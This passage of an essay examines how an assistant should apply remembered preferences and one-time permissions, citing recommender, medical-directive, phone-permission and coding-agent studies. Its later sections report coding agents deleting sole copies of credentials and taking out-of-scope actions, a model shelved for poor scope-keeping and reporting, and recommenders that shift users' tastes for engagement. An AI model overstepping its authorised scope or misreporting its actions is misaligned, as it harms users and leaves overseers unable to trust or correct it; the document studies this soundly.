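Many later recommenders separate long-term taste from what someone wants in the current session, such as one visit to a shop or one evening of music. In *Compositions of Variant Experts for Integrating Short-Term and Long-Term Preferences*, Do, Le and Lauw (2025) describe a listener whose history is nearly all rock and hip-hop but who is now playing a pop hit. A short-term model uses only the current session, so it would suggest more pop to anyone who had just played the same songs. A long-term model uses earlier sessions or a profile of the listener, so it would suggest rock.

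Do and colleagues compared one model of each kind on data from two online shops. For each item a shopper later chose, they checked which model had ranked it higher. The long-term model won 39% of the time on average in one shop and 38% in the other, counting ties as half a win. It always won for some shoppers and never won for others. These figures show that neither kind of model is enough for everyone, but they don't show that 39% of shopping comes from lasting taste, because a model can also win by being better designed.

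The system that Do and colleagues propose runs several models together. A small learned function, called a gate, uses the user's history and current session to give each model a weight, with the weights adding up to one. For an assistant, the request takes the place of the session. "I have a 9 a.m. meeting" should shift weight away from the holiday remark, much as three pop songs in a row shift it away from rock. But the gate learns from many choices that shoppers actually made, and an assistant may never have seen this user book a work trip.

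A context-aware recommender estimates a score for each combination of user, item and context, where an ordinary one considers only the user and the item. It might suggest a documentary to someone alone on a Tuesday and a cartoon to the same person on Saturday morning with the children. Engineers can filter out records from other contexts before estimating the scores, remove unsuitable suggestions afterwards, or include context in the model as another variable.

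These methods all need a lot of data. According to a later magazine version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, the average Netflix user in the data had rated 208 films. Splitting those ratings by weekday or weekend, and by whether the user watched alone or in company, would leave about 52 for each combination. Some contexts also turn out not to matter. Koren found no seasonal or weekly patterns in the film ratings that helped prediction much. An assistant with one sentence about flights can't learn from data which parts of the context matter, so it has to work that out from what it knows about holidays and meetings.

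Cross-domain recommendation uses a person's taste in one kind of thing, such as novels, to predict their taste in another, such as films. This needs a link between the two, such as people who use both services or a feature that both kinds of item share, like genre. Shared features can mislead. Flights and hotels both have prices, so a system might infer that someone who always takes the cheapest flight also wants the cheapest hotel, but some people save on flights so that they can afford a good hotel. Whether the preference carries over depends on the user's reason for it, which a price history doesn't contain.

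### What recent measurements found

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million real social media events, such as likes, views and skips, from 200 users over 30 days. It traces 1,554 interests that each had a sustained record and groups them by how they changed over time. Users kept coming back to 77% of these interests. Another 13% were fading, 8% were emerging, and 1% were short bursts that did not develop further.

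These figures probably make people look steadier than they are. The period is only a month, and interests that lasted a day or two had little chance of being counted as sustained. Each "user" is also a blend. To protect privacy, the underlying data set pools about ten real people with similar interests and draws an artificial history from the pool, so one person's sudden loss of interest would hardly show. Even so, about one interest in eight was fading within the month. Jiang and colleagues treat interests tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation as a separate kind, which may expire once the occasion is over. (They also test whether language models notice the expiry, which the models often fail to do.)

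*PersonaMem-v3* covers six services, including Instagram, a chatbot and a calendar, but it can't show whether people's tastes carry over from one to another. Jiang and colleagues generated each user's histories on all six from a single profile, so the histories are consistent by design.

In *Trait, Not State*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) followed real individuals for longer, to find out how long a reader's choice of documents stays recognisable. They work at Glasp, a service for highlighting passages on web pages, and they built a fixed profile of each reader from up to twenty documents the reader had highlighted in their first six months. They then mixed a few documents the reader highlighted later with about forty that other people highlighted in the same later period. They ranked this set using the reader's old profile, and again using the profiles of three readers with similar interests.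 The score was how much better the reader's own profile was than the others at placing that reader's documents near the top.

In the first month after the profile was frozen, its advantage averaged 0.188 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. Nakayashiki and Watanabe could test 212 of the readers again six to twelve months later, and for them the advantage was the same size as before, with an uncertainty range from a 15% loss to an 18% gain. After two years the estimate was 17% lower, but only 65 readers were left, so the drop could be chance. About nine-tenths of the advantage remained when the test excluded every website in the original profile, so readers weren't simply going back to the same sites.

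Readers changed a little. A profile from the more recent half of a reader's history predicted their current reading with a score of 0.466, compared with 0.424 for one from the older half, so the older profile was still about 91% as good. These results come from unusually committed readers, since only one user record in 472 met the study's conditions, which included highlighting at least sixty documents over at least a year. The study would also have excluded anyone whose life changed so much that they stopped using Glasp.

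*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) reports far more change among 99,355 Amazon users who had reviewed electronics or clothing. Bae gave each user a drift score that combines how much the mix of product categories changed from month to month, how much the user's average rating moved, and what share of the items were new to that user. The quarter of users with the highest scores formed the high-drift group, the quarter with the lowest scores formed the low-drift group, and the rest formed the middle group. The change in categories averaged 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the typical user, every item in every month was new.

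Most of this drift may not reflect a change of taste. Someone who buys a phone charger in March doesn't need another in April, and if they buy a shirt instead, the two months share no category and get the maximum score for change. The drift groups also don't match how predictable people were. SASRec, a standard recommender that Bae used for comparison, had a higher ranking score for high-drift users (0.0623) than for low-drift users (0.0478), while Bae's own system did better on low-drift users. If the drift score measured how quickly old evidence goes out of date, both systems should have done worse on the high-drift group.

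The Glasp and Amazon results are compatible because they measure different things. A person can have recognisable taste for years and still never buy a second kettle. Tastes that people exercise repeatedly, such as a liking for window seats, look durable. Needs end when someone meets them, and wishes tied to an occasion end with it. "Always book the cheapest flight" could be any of these. If the user is thrifty by habit, it will probably still hold in five months, but if they were trying to keep one summer's holiday within budget, it may have lapsed once they paid for the trip. The wording is the same in both cases, which is another reason to store the occasion with the preference.

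### When acting on a preference changes it

How long a preference lasts is harder to measure when a system has been acting on it all along. Koren notes that Netflix's recommendations led to 60% of its rentals, so customers were often rating films it had recommended. Nakayashiki and Watanabe say that they can't separate what readers chose from what they happened to see. A reader's interests may look stable partly because websites keep showing them similar content.

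An assistant has the same difficulty if it shows the user only the cheapest flights. As in agency law, acceptance is weak evidence when the user never saw an alternative. The user could stop caring about price after the second booking and still book ten cheap flights in a row.

The user may also really come to prefer what they get, which is called induced drift. Suppose someone's inclination towards dawn flights over evening ones starts at 50%, and each dawn flight moves it a tenth of the remaining way to 100%. After ten dawn flights, it is about 83%. The assistant's guess that they prefer dawn flights is now right, but largely because the assistant kept acting on it.

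Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse this loop mathematically in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. Their recommender treats each user's tastes as fixed and estimates them, but the tastes move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns what its users like. The outcome depends largely on how it balances exploiting, which means recommending what already looks best, against exploring, which means trying other things to learn more. A recommender that exploits more can push users towards extremes, and its estimates then match tastes it has helped to change.

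In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual measures of success don't detect whether a system has changed its users' tastes. A system that completely replaced someone's tastes would still score well as long as the person kept clicking. A system optimized for long-term engagement even has an incentive to change tastes, because some are easier to satisfy than others.

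Their remedy is to estimate the shift before anyone uses the new recommender. They train a model on past sessions to infer a user's tastes from the choices the user made. They then simulate the user's future step by step: the new recommender offers a list, the simulated user chooses, the choice joins the history, and the model updates its estimate of the tastes. To judge whether the resulting shift is a problem, they compare it with one that they are willing to trust:

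D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at time *t* with the recommender running, uₜ is their taste by then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the taste they would have had under the trusted shift. E is the average over possible futures. *D* is large when people enjoy their choices only because the system has changed them. If a user now values a dawn flight at 8 but would otherwise have valued it at 3, that flight adds 5 to the total.

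Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trusted shift be the way tastes would change if the system made random recommendations, which roughly stands in for having no recommender. They accept that this standard is too strict, because it would also flag a recommender that introduced somebody to a new favourite composer.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree, so a system can shift people's tastes without planning for the long term. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the one-step recommender, which scored 40% worse than one penalised for causing shifts. The simulated users followed an existing theory of preference change. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how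 much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

An assistant can keep its record of a user's preferences reliable without running a simulation. It can note whether the user saw alternatives before agreeing, and give more weight to one cheap flight the user chose over an evening flight than to ten it booked unprompted. It can also offer the evening flight now and then, even when it expects the user to decline. This takes a few seconds of the user's attention, but a refusal is then evidence of what the user prefers.

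### Wishes about medical treatment

An advance directive, a document in which people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide, is probably the closest thing in ordinary life to a saved instruction. The person writes it in one situation, and someone else applies it in another, sometimes with a life at stake.

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies in which researchers asked people about their end-of-life wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate it, more than 70% of answers stayed the same. Wishes were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness. Decisions to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than decisions to accept it.

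Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, found less stability in 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Some of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable after a single change, and used the highest figure where a study gave several. Patients were asked between two and seven times. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions, while the length of the follow-up made no detectable difference.

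Repeated questions can produce that pattern even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose every patient has a fixed view but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, because of a bad night or a misread question. After two rounds of questions, 18% of patients would appear to have changed their minds, and after seven rounds, 52% would. These stray answers are like Koren's one-day deviations, and they make a high count of changed answers weak evidence that earlier wishes have expired.

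Noise can't explain everything, though, because the changes often follow events. In studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Patients who felt hopeless moved towards preferring comfort to a longer life, and in one study those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, who said whether they would accept treatment in six states of illness. After 18 months, 86% had the same preferences. Illness and the death of a relative affected people's answers, but age, sex and marital status didn't.

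Preferences can also change without a change in health. In a study described in I.M. Matters (2012), a publication for internal medicine specialists, nearly half the patients were inconsistent about treatment over two years. Change was more common among those whose health had worsened, but also occurred among those whose health was stable. Patients with an advance directive were just as likely to change as those without one. Auriemma and colleagues found greater stability among people who had planned ahead, so the evidence is mixed. People who plan ahead may have firmer views to start with.

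The evidence is mixed on whether broad aims last longer than particular choices. If they did, an assistant could store the aims and work out the rest. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* gives some evidence that aims last. Frail older people rated the importance of six aims up to three times over 24 weeks. Five aims, including comfort and independence, kept the same importance for at least 80% of participants, but living longer did so for only 61%. Most participants had rated the five stable aims as important from the start, and an assistant has little need to store an aim that nearly everybody shares. Living longer would have been more useful to record because people differed on it, with fewer than half rating it important at the start, but it was the least stable. Murali and colleagues also found no difference in how often broad goals and specific treatment preferences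 changed.

Some differences between answers have nothing to do with time. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a systematic review of people with several long-term illnesses, found that most were willing to have treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation when asked about their present state of health. Willingness fell when researchers asked them to imagine being terminally ill or dependent on others. This is a matter of scope. A patient who has said yes to a ventilator for pneumonia hasn't necessarily said yes to one in the last week of a terminal cancer, even if they gave the answer yesterday. (Phone permissions work in a similar way, as when someone lets a map see their location but not a game.)

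When a patient can't answer, doctors often turn to a relative, whose position resembles an AI assistant's. The relative knows the patient, remembers some remarks, and has to predict a choice in a situation the two may never have discussed. Researchers test this by giving patients hypothetical cases and separately asking relatives to guess the patients' answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed these tests in 2006 and found that relatives often guessed wrong, even those the patients had chosen for the role. The researchers Fried and Rebecca Sudore, quoted in I.M. Matters, concluded that written instructions, known as advance directives, frequently fail to improve what doctors and relatives know about a patient's wishes.

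If people who have known someone for decades make such mistakes, an assistant shouldn't be confident about unfamiliar cases after a few months of chat. Flights are an easier subject, though. Most people who give an opinion on cheap flights have taken several, so their opinion is probably steadier than one about ventilators, which hardly anyone giving an opinion has been on. In one of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, the patients who changed most had no clear preference to begin with. The medical evidence is also narrow. According to *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, most research on how older people's wishes change has involved white adults in North America or Europe.

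### From recommendations to an assistant's decisions

The recommender studies are about clicks, purchases, ratings and highlights, which are stronger evidence than statements in some ways and weaker in others. A click is weak evidence on its own. Jiang and colleagues note that someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it, or may just be busy. They accept a long-term preference only after many separate events support it. For explicit evidence such as likes, each event scores one point and the minimum score is 20. A person can state a preference in a single sentence, such as "I hate early flights."

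But that sentence is a single observation from a single day, so an assistant can't average out a bad evening as Koren's model can over hundreds of ratings. A statement can also exaggerate in a way that a viewing history can't, because people freely say "always" about things they would give up at the first inconvenience. If the user's bookings conflict with what they said, the assistant shouldn't automatically trust either one. Evening flights booked for work suggest that "always" had exceptions, but not that the user has stopped wanting cheap holidays.

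A poor recommendation also does little harm. Nearly 64% of the events that Jiang and colleagues used were posts the user had skipped, and a feed can work well even when users skip most posts. Bae's system, which tied with its best rival on ranking quality, put the product the user turned to next among its top ten suggestions only about 11% of the time. That may be useful for a shop, which can fill a page with suggestions and let the customer ignore most of them, but the assistant buys only one ticket. So a finding that old data improves predictions on average doesn't mean that an old preference is reliable enough to spend money on.

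We can infer little about a particular instruction from how long tastes last on average. Nakayashiki and Watanabe show that a year-old profile can still pick out a reader's documents from other people's. A travel assistant with an equally good profile could infer that a user generally likes bargains. It still couldn't predict whether they would pay £70 to avoid a risky connection on the way to a meeting, because how someone differs from other people doesn't determine how they would weigh one of their own wishes against another.

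On drift, the medical studies support agency law's approach, which gives more weight to events than to elapsed time. A fixed expiry date would discard lasting tastes along with temporary preferences such as holiday budgets, much like the decay that made Koren's predictions worse. An assistant with access to the user's calendar or recent messages can often tell that the user has changed jobs, but the user may reasonably not want it searching their messages for signs of a bereavement.

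Recommenders rarely ask about preferences because they can put rock and pop on the same screen and see which one the listener plays. An assistant that books flights doesn't get such easy feedback unless it arranges some, most simply by showing the user two flights and letting them choose before it pays. Murali and colleagues similarly want doctors to prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance. Doctors sometimes have to use the record because the patient is unconscious, but an assistant can usually reach a user who needs a flight next Tuesday.

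## Does permission given once cover the next action?

A preference helps an assistant choose between actions, while a permission allows it to act. A user who says "always book the cheapest flight" is stating a preference, and one who says "you can pay with my card" is giving permission. An assistant can make a sensible guess about a preference it doesn't know, but it has to stop if it lacks permission, as an agent without actual authority does in law. Even if it is certain that the user wants the evening flight, it may not have permission to charge the ticket to a card that the user offered for a holiday.

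Being allowed to do something is also different from being asked to do it. A user who lets an assistant search their email for a booking reference hasn't asked it to read their other messages, and may be unpleasantly surprised if it mentions a letter from their doctor.

An assistant that applies a preference too broadly usually gives the user a worse version of something they asked for, but one that applies a permission too broadly does something the user never agreed to and may be unable to undo it. For example, it can't retrieve a passport scan from a travel agency's computers after sending it. Other people may also be harmed. An assistant allowed to share the user's travel plans with their spouse could post them to a group chat, revealing when a colleague on the same trip will be away from home.

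Smartphones have had this problem for years. Once a user lets an app read their location or text messages, the app can use that permission thousands of times.

### What phone users wanted to allow

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, lent modified Android phones to 36 people for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used protected data and sometimes took a screenshot. Afterwards, participants saw the screenshots, learned what the app had been doing, and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, most commonly because the app didn't seem to need the data. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant said. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see running, and 43% of those from apps running out of sight.

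At the time, most Android phones asked for all of an app's permissions when the user installed it. iPhones, and soon newer Android phones, asked the user the first time an app requested each kind of data, then applied the answer to every later request.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, compared people's first answers about app permissions with their later ones. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each participant's phone showed a description of something an app had just done, and the participant said whether they would have allowed it. The same combination of app, data and visibility could come up to three times.

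Asking at installation matched the typical participant's answers only 25% of the time. It lets every later request through, and participants wanted to refuse 60% of them. Asking on first use matched their answers 84% of the time. About half of its mistakes let unwanted requests through, and the rest blocked welcome ones.

But the 84% figure combines two groups. Just over half the participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, so their first answer predicted later ones 93% of the time. The other 47% varied their answers with the circumstances, and their first answer predicted later ones only 64% of the time, which is too unreliable for an assistant to act on without asking again.

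Wijesekera and colleagues also cite their earlier fieldwork, in which people made conflicting decisions nearly 50% of the time, for example by refusing an app something and later allowing it. Another research team had removed such reversals from its data, but Wijesekera and colleagues argue that they happen because people want different things in different circumstances, not because people make mistakes.

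Participants lost nothing by refusing, since the app got the data whatever they answered. The researchers expect that many of those who refused everything would become more selective if a refusal stopped an app from working. In that case, more people would decide by context, and asking on first use would probably do worse than 84%.

### Contextual integrity

The phone researchers explain these results with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the situation and violates privacy if it defies what the person expected. Those norms depend on the context, the type of information and the recipient's role. Someone following directions in Google Maps expects the app to access their location. The same person may object if it checks their location while they are playing a game, because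 it is no longer giving them directions.

The 2017 results fit this account. The name of the app asking for data didn't help predict whether a participant would agree. The best predictors were whether the participant could see that the app was running and, if not, which other app they had open. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that people become warier of any request when something sensitive, such as a banking app, is on the screen.

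Asking once for each combination of these cues raised accuracy only from 64% to 67% at best for the participants who decided by context, and it required more questions. A classifier, a program that learned from other people's answers as well as the user's own, did better. It gave each prediction a probability, so the phone could act on the more certain ones and ask the user about the rest. After each user had answered a dozen questions, the classifier was right 96.8% of the time for the typical participant.

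For people who decided by context, who most needed the classifier, it made 43% fewer errors than asking on first use but still got about one decision in five wrong. When it relied only on other people's answers, it was right about 56% of the time for this group, barely better than chance. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user would agree to something just because most users do.

The classifier only had to detect that something relevant had changed since the user last answered. It did not have to understand the situation in full, which the researchers think may be impossible for a phone. An assistant can make a similar check before it uses the card again. Even without understanding the user's finances, it can notice that the user offered the card for a holiday and the new charge is for a work trip.

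Phones have since moved in this direction. Android and iOS still ask when an app first requests sensitive data, but users can now share their location once, only while using the app, or all the time. The "while using the app" option makes the visibility cue part of the permission. Android also withdraws permissions from apps the user hasn't opened for several months.

### Why asking every time fails

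People can't answer a question before every action, although asking each time would respect context perfectly. In the 2017 study, apps requested sensitive data about once every six seconds per participant, or about 14,400 times a day. Even a rule that was right 85% of the time would make more than 2,000 mistakes a day.

People stop reading the prompts long before that point. Someone who sees many harmless prompts gets used to approving them and approves the harmful one too, an effect called habituation. Both phone studies treat habituation as the main reason to limit prompts, though neither measured it.

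Asking more often can protect the user less, because people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions in a month, and the user would object to ten of them. If it asks about all 1,000 and the user reads one prompt in ten, they will catch about one of the ten. If it asks about only 40, including seven of the ten, and the user reads every prompt, they will catch seven. This works only if the assistant chooses the right 40, so an assistant that is bad at judging what a permission covers can't solve the problem by asking less.

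### Coding agents that go beyond the task

Coding agents write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, often with little supervision. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often these agents take unauthorised actions while carrying out a harmless request. In one test, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a live system's login details. The request permits some deletion, but the agent has to work out how much. Three of the four products tested deleted the login details.

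The researchers wrote two versions of 76 such tasks, identical except for a passage in one stating what the user had authorised. They ran both versions on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without its usual permission prompts. When Claude Code used the model GLM-4.6, removing the passage raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

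A larger set of 500 tasks gives weaker evidence that stating a boundary makes agents respect it. The researchers also varied several other features of these tasks, including the wording of the request and the number of distracting files. GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of tasks with no stated boundary and in about 12% of those with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance. The 76 tasks were hand-picked, so they show that a stated boundary can matter a great deal, but not that it usually does.

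The product made more difference than the wording. OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask whether it should continue, went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands still completed 75% of its tasks, excluding runs that timed out, compared with 70% to 74% for the others.

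These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic scoring was strict. When people checked 50 runs, they thought six of the 25 marked as out of scope were defensible. The models tested are no longer the newest, but newer ones can still have the problem. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned release. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in tests of keeping to its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). People had expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A model can evidently become better at working alone without becoming better at recognising what it may do. Poor reporting makes this worse, because users can't withdraw a permission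 if they don't know how the model is using it.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding beforehand what an assistant may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Its assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

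One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing permissions, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
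|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who decided every action, and about 15 points less than people who had a model review actions first. Only the 20-point difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided every action, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing rules.

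Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Before the simulated day, participants had said that the assistant should never take certain actions, but they approved 24 of the 56 such cases that came back to them under "ask" rules.

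Yan can't say why people who had written rules approved more. They may have trusted the prompts more because they had asked for them, or paid less attention because they felt they had already dealt with safety. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone. The result was similar when those later recruits were left out.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, though. Yan defines overreach relative to the assigned task, and people may welcome an action that goes beyond it. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and they may have thought it was a good idea. If someone understands what they are approving, the approval gives the assistant permission it previously lacked. The study can't distinguish informed approvals from careless ones, and it didn't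 put participants' own money or messages at risk.

The categories may also have been too broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped the assistant from paying for the airport ride the participant had asked for, while "always allow" would have let it buy the lounge pass. But that doesn't explain the answers about private information. Both actions there were overreach, and "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, yet only ten of the 35 participants chose it. The participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and someone who can't foresee the cases has a good reason to choose "ask".

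A rule also works only if the software recognises what it covers. Yan separately built a program that used a language model to categorise 120 software tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### How far an approval reaches in current products

Coding agents have the most detailed approval settings, and Claude Code's are well documented. In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. The user can then approve only that action or, often, grant a broader permission.

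| Answer in Claude Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Yes | This action only |
| Yes, for file edits in this session | Further edits until the session ends |
| Yes, and don't ask again for this command | Matching commands in all future sessions on the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Later actions, which a second model reviews in place of the user |

Anthropic says that a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the option named. If the prompt can't show everything that a broader approval would allow, Claude Code offers only a one-time approval. This is close to the legal requirement of informed consent to a specified type of act. Refusals take priority over permissions, so a narrow "allow" can't make an exception to a broad "deny".

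These limits restrict permission by command and project, but not by purpose. A programmer might approve a command that runs a project's tests when the tests are harmless. Months later, a colleague adds a test that sends real emails, and the saved permission still covers the command. The same command now has different consequences, and phone permissions have the same fault when judged by contextual integrity. Ending file-edit approvals with the session reduces this risk because the circumstances have less time to change.

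The documentation also distinguishes an instruction from an enforced rule. Telling Claude in a message to ask before deleting anything affects what it tries to do, but Claude Code's permission rules determine what it can do. Similarly, a line stored in an assistant's persistent memory, such as "ask before spending over £50", depends on the model to follow it unless the product turns it into a rule that the model can't override.

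By November 2026, Claude Code had switched from manual mode to auto mode as the default for most sessions that a user starts in the terminal, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks any that go beyond the user's request. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace a person's review of sensitive operations. Yan describes a similar mixture in OpenAI's Codex, which combines several approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox that restricts where the agent can work.

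Auto mode is a reasonable response to habituation. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant while cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten. But auto mode relies on this second model to decide what the user's request covers, using much the same evidence as the first. If the user never said whether the card was for work trips, the reviewing model won't find that information in the conversation either.

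### How narrowly to read a permission

The best reason to read permissions narrowly is that, as Wijesekera and colleagues point out, a user can always grant access later but can't take back data that an app has already disclosed. Silence is also a poor sign of consent when the user may not know an action is possible. Someone who lets an assistant read their calendar has probably never considered whether it might tell a hotel about their hospital appointment.

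If the assistant reads every permission as narrowly as possible, however, it has to ask the user before every action. In Yan's study, people who were asked every time still approved 40% of the overreach. They had only 18 decisions to make in a session of about eleven minutes, and they would be unlikely to do better after a month of real use.

An assistant should interpret a permission more narrowly when the context changes. Permission to pay for a holiday flight can reasonably cover the airport tax, but not a hotel deposit or booking through a new travel agency that wants to keep the card number. The more harm a mistake would do, the smaller the change that should make the assistant ask again.

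When the assistant asks for permission, it can also ask about similar future actions. "Shall I pay £140 for this work flight, and may I use the same card for other work flights under £200?" takes little longer to answer than a request for a single approval, and the reply establishes what the permission is for and how much the assistant can spend. Yan similarly suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the assistant could propose a rule for that person and still ask about new recipients. As in agency law, though, repeated approval counts only if the user knew what they were approving.

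For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would suit moving a calendar entry, but not publishing a post, since someone may read it before the user deletes it. The countdown also doesn't protect other people. A user can approve sending their own passport number to an airline, but if the booking includes a colleague, the assistant still needs to know whether the colleague has agreed to share theirs.

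## When is a question worth what it costs?

A clarifying question lets the assistant find out what the user wants before it acts, but answering always takes some of the user's time, even if only a few seconds. Whether the question is worth asking depends on how likely the assistant is to make a mistake without it, and how much that mistake would matter. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a remembered preference, calculating this value takes one line of algebra.

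### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the chance that the old preference applies to the new request. Let *G* be the gain if the assistant does what the user wants, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *c* the cost of asking, all in the same units. An assistant that applies the preference without asking can expect

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If it asks and the answer settles the matter, it does the right thing either way and gets *G* − *c*. Asking is therefore better when

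*c* < (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by how much better it is to be right than wrong. The rule assumes that applying the preference is the best the assistant could do without asking.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the flight example, that the assistant is 90% sure "always book the cheapest flight" covers the trip to the 9 a.m. meeting, and that the right booking is worth 10. If the wrong flight would spoil the user's morning, a loss of 5, a question is worth up to 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5. If the ticket is non-refundable and a mistake would mean buying another at the last minute, a loss of 90, a question is worth up to 0.1 × (10 + 90) = 10.

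Now suppose the user can swap the wrong ticket for the right one afterwards, at a cost of 2. A mistake then costs only 2, so a question is worth at most 0.2. This assumes the user notices the mistake. If only half of users would notice, and the rest would suffer the spoiled morning, the average mistake costs 8.5 and a question is worth up to 0.85.

If booking nothing is harmless, a question's value stops rising once the stakes are high enough. With a loss of 90, booking without asking has an expected value of zero (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90). If the loss is any larger, an assistant that can't ask does better to book nothing. It then misses only the gain of 10, so a question is worth at most 10. But if the user has to be at the meeting, booking nothing also does harm, and the question is worth more.

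### Why confidence isn't enough

Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. The assistant is 90% sure in all three cases above, so such a system must treat them alike. With a threshold of 85% it never asks, even about the non-refundable ticket. With a threshold of 95% it always asks, even when the user could fix a mistake for less trouble than answering. If a question costs 1, the right threshold is different in each case:

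| Situation | Cost of a mistake, compared with the right booking | Most a question is worth at 90% confidence | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled morning | 15 | 1.5 | About 93% |
| Non-refundable ticket | 100 | 10 | 99% |
| User can swap the ticket | 2 | 0.2 | 50% |

The best confidence threshold also depends on how inconvenient it is to be asked. In the earlier example of a hundred requests, acting above 70% confidence led to nine wrong bookings and ten questions, while acting above 90% led to three wrong bookings and forty questions. Suppose each wrong booking counts as 15 points of inconvenience. If a question counts as 1 point, the 90% threshold is better, with a total of 85 points against 145. If a question counts as 4 points, the 70% threshold is better, with 175 points against 205.

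Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, argued in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because that also depends on the consequences. If a flight has only middle seats left, an assistant gains nothing by asking whether the user prefers an aisle or a window seat, even if it has no idea which they prefer.

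Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the idea to everyday software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, could add meetings mentioned in a user's email to a calendar. It estimated how likely the user was to want this help, then did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was moderate, and acted when it was high.

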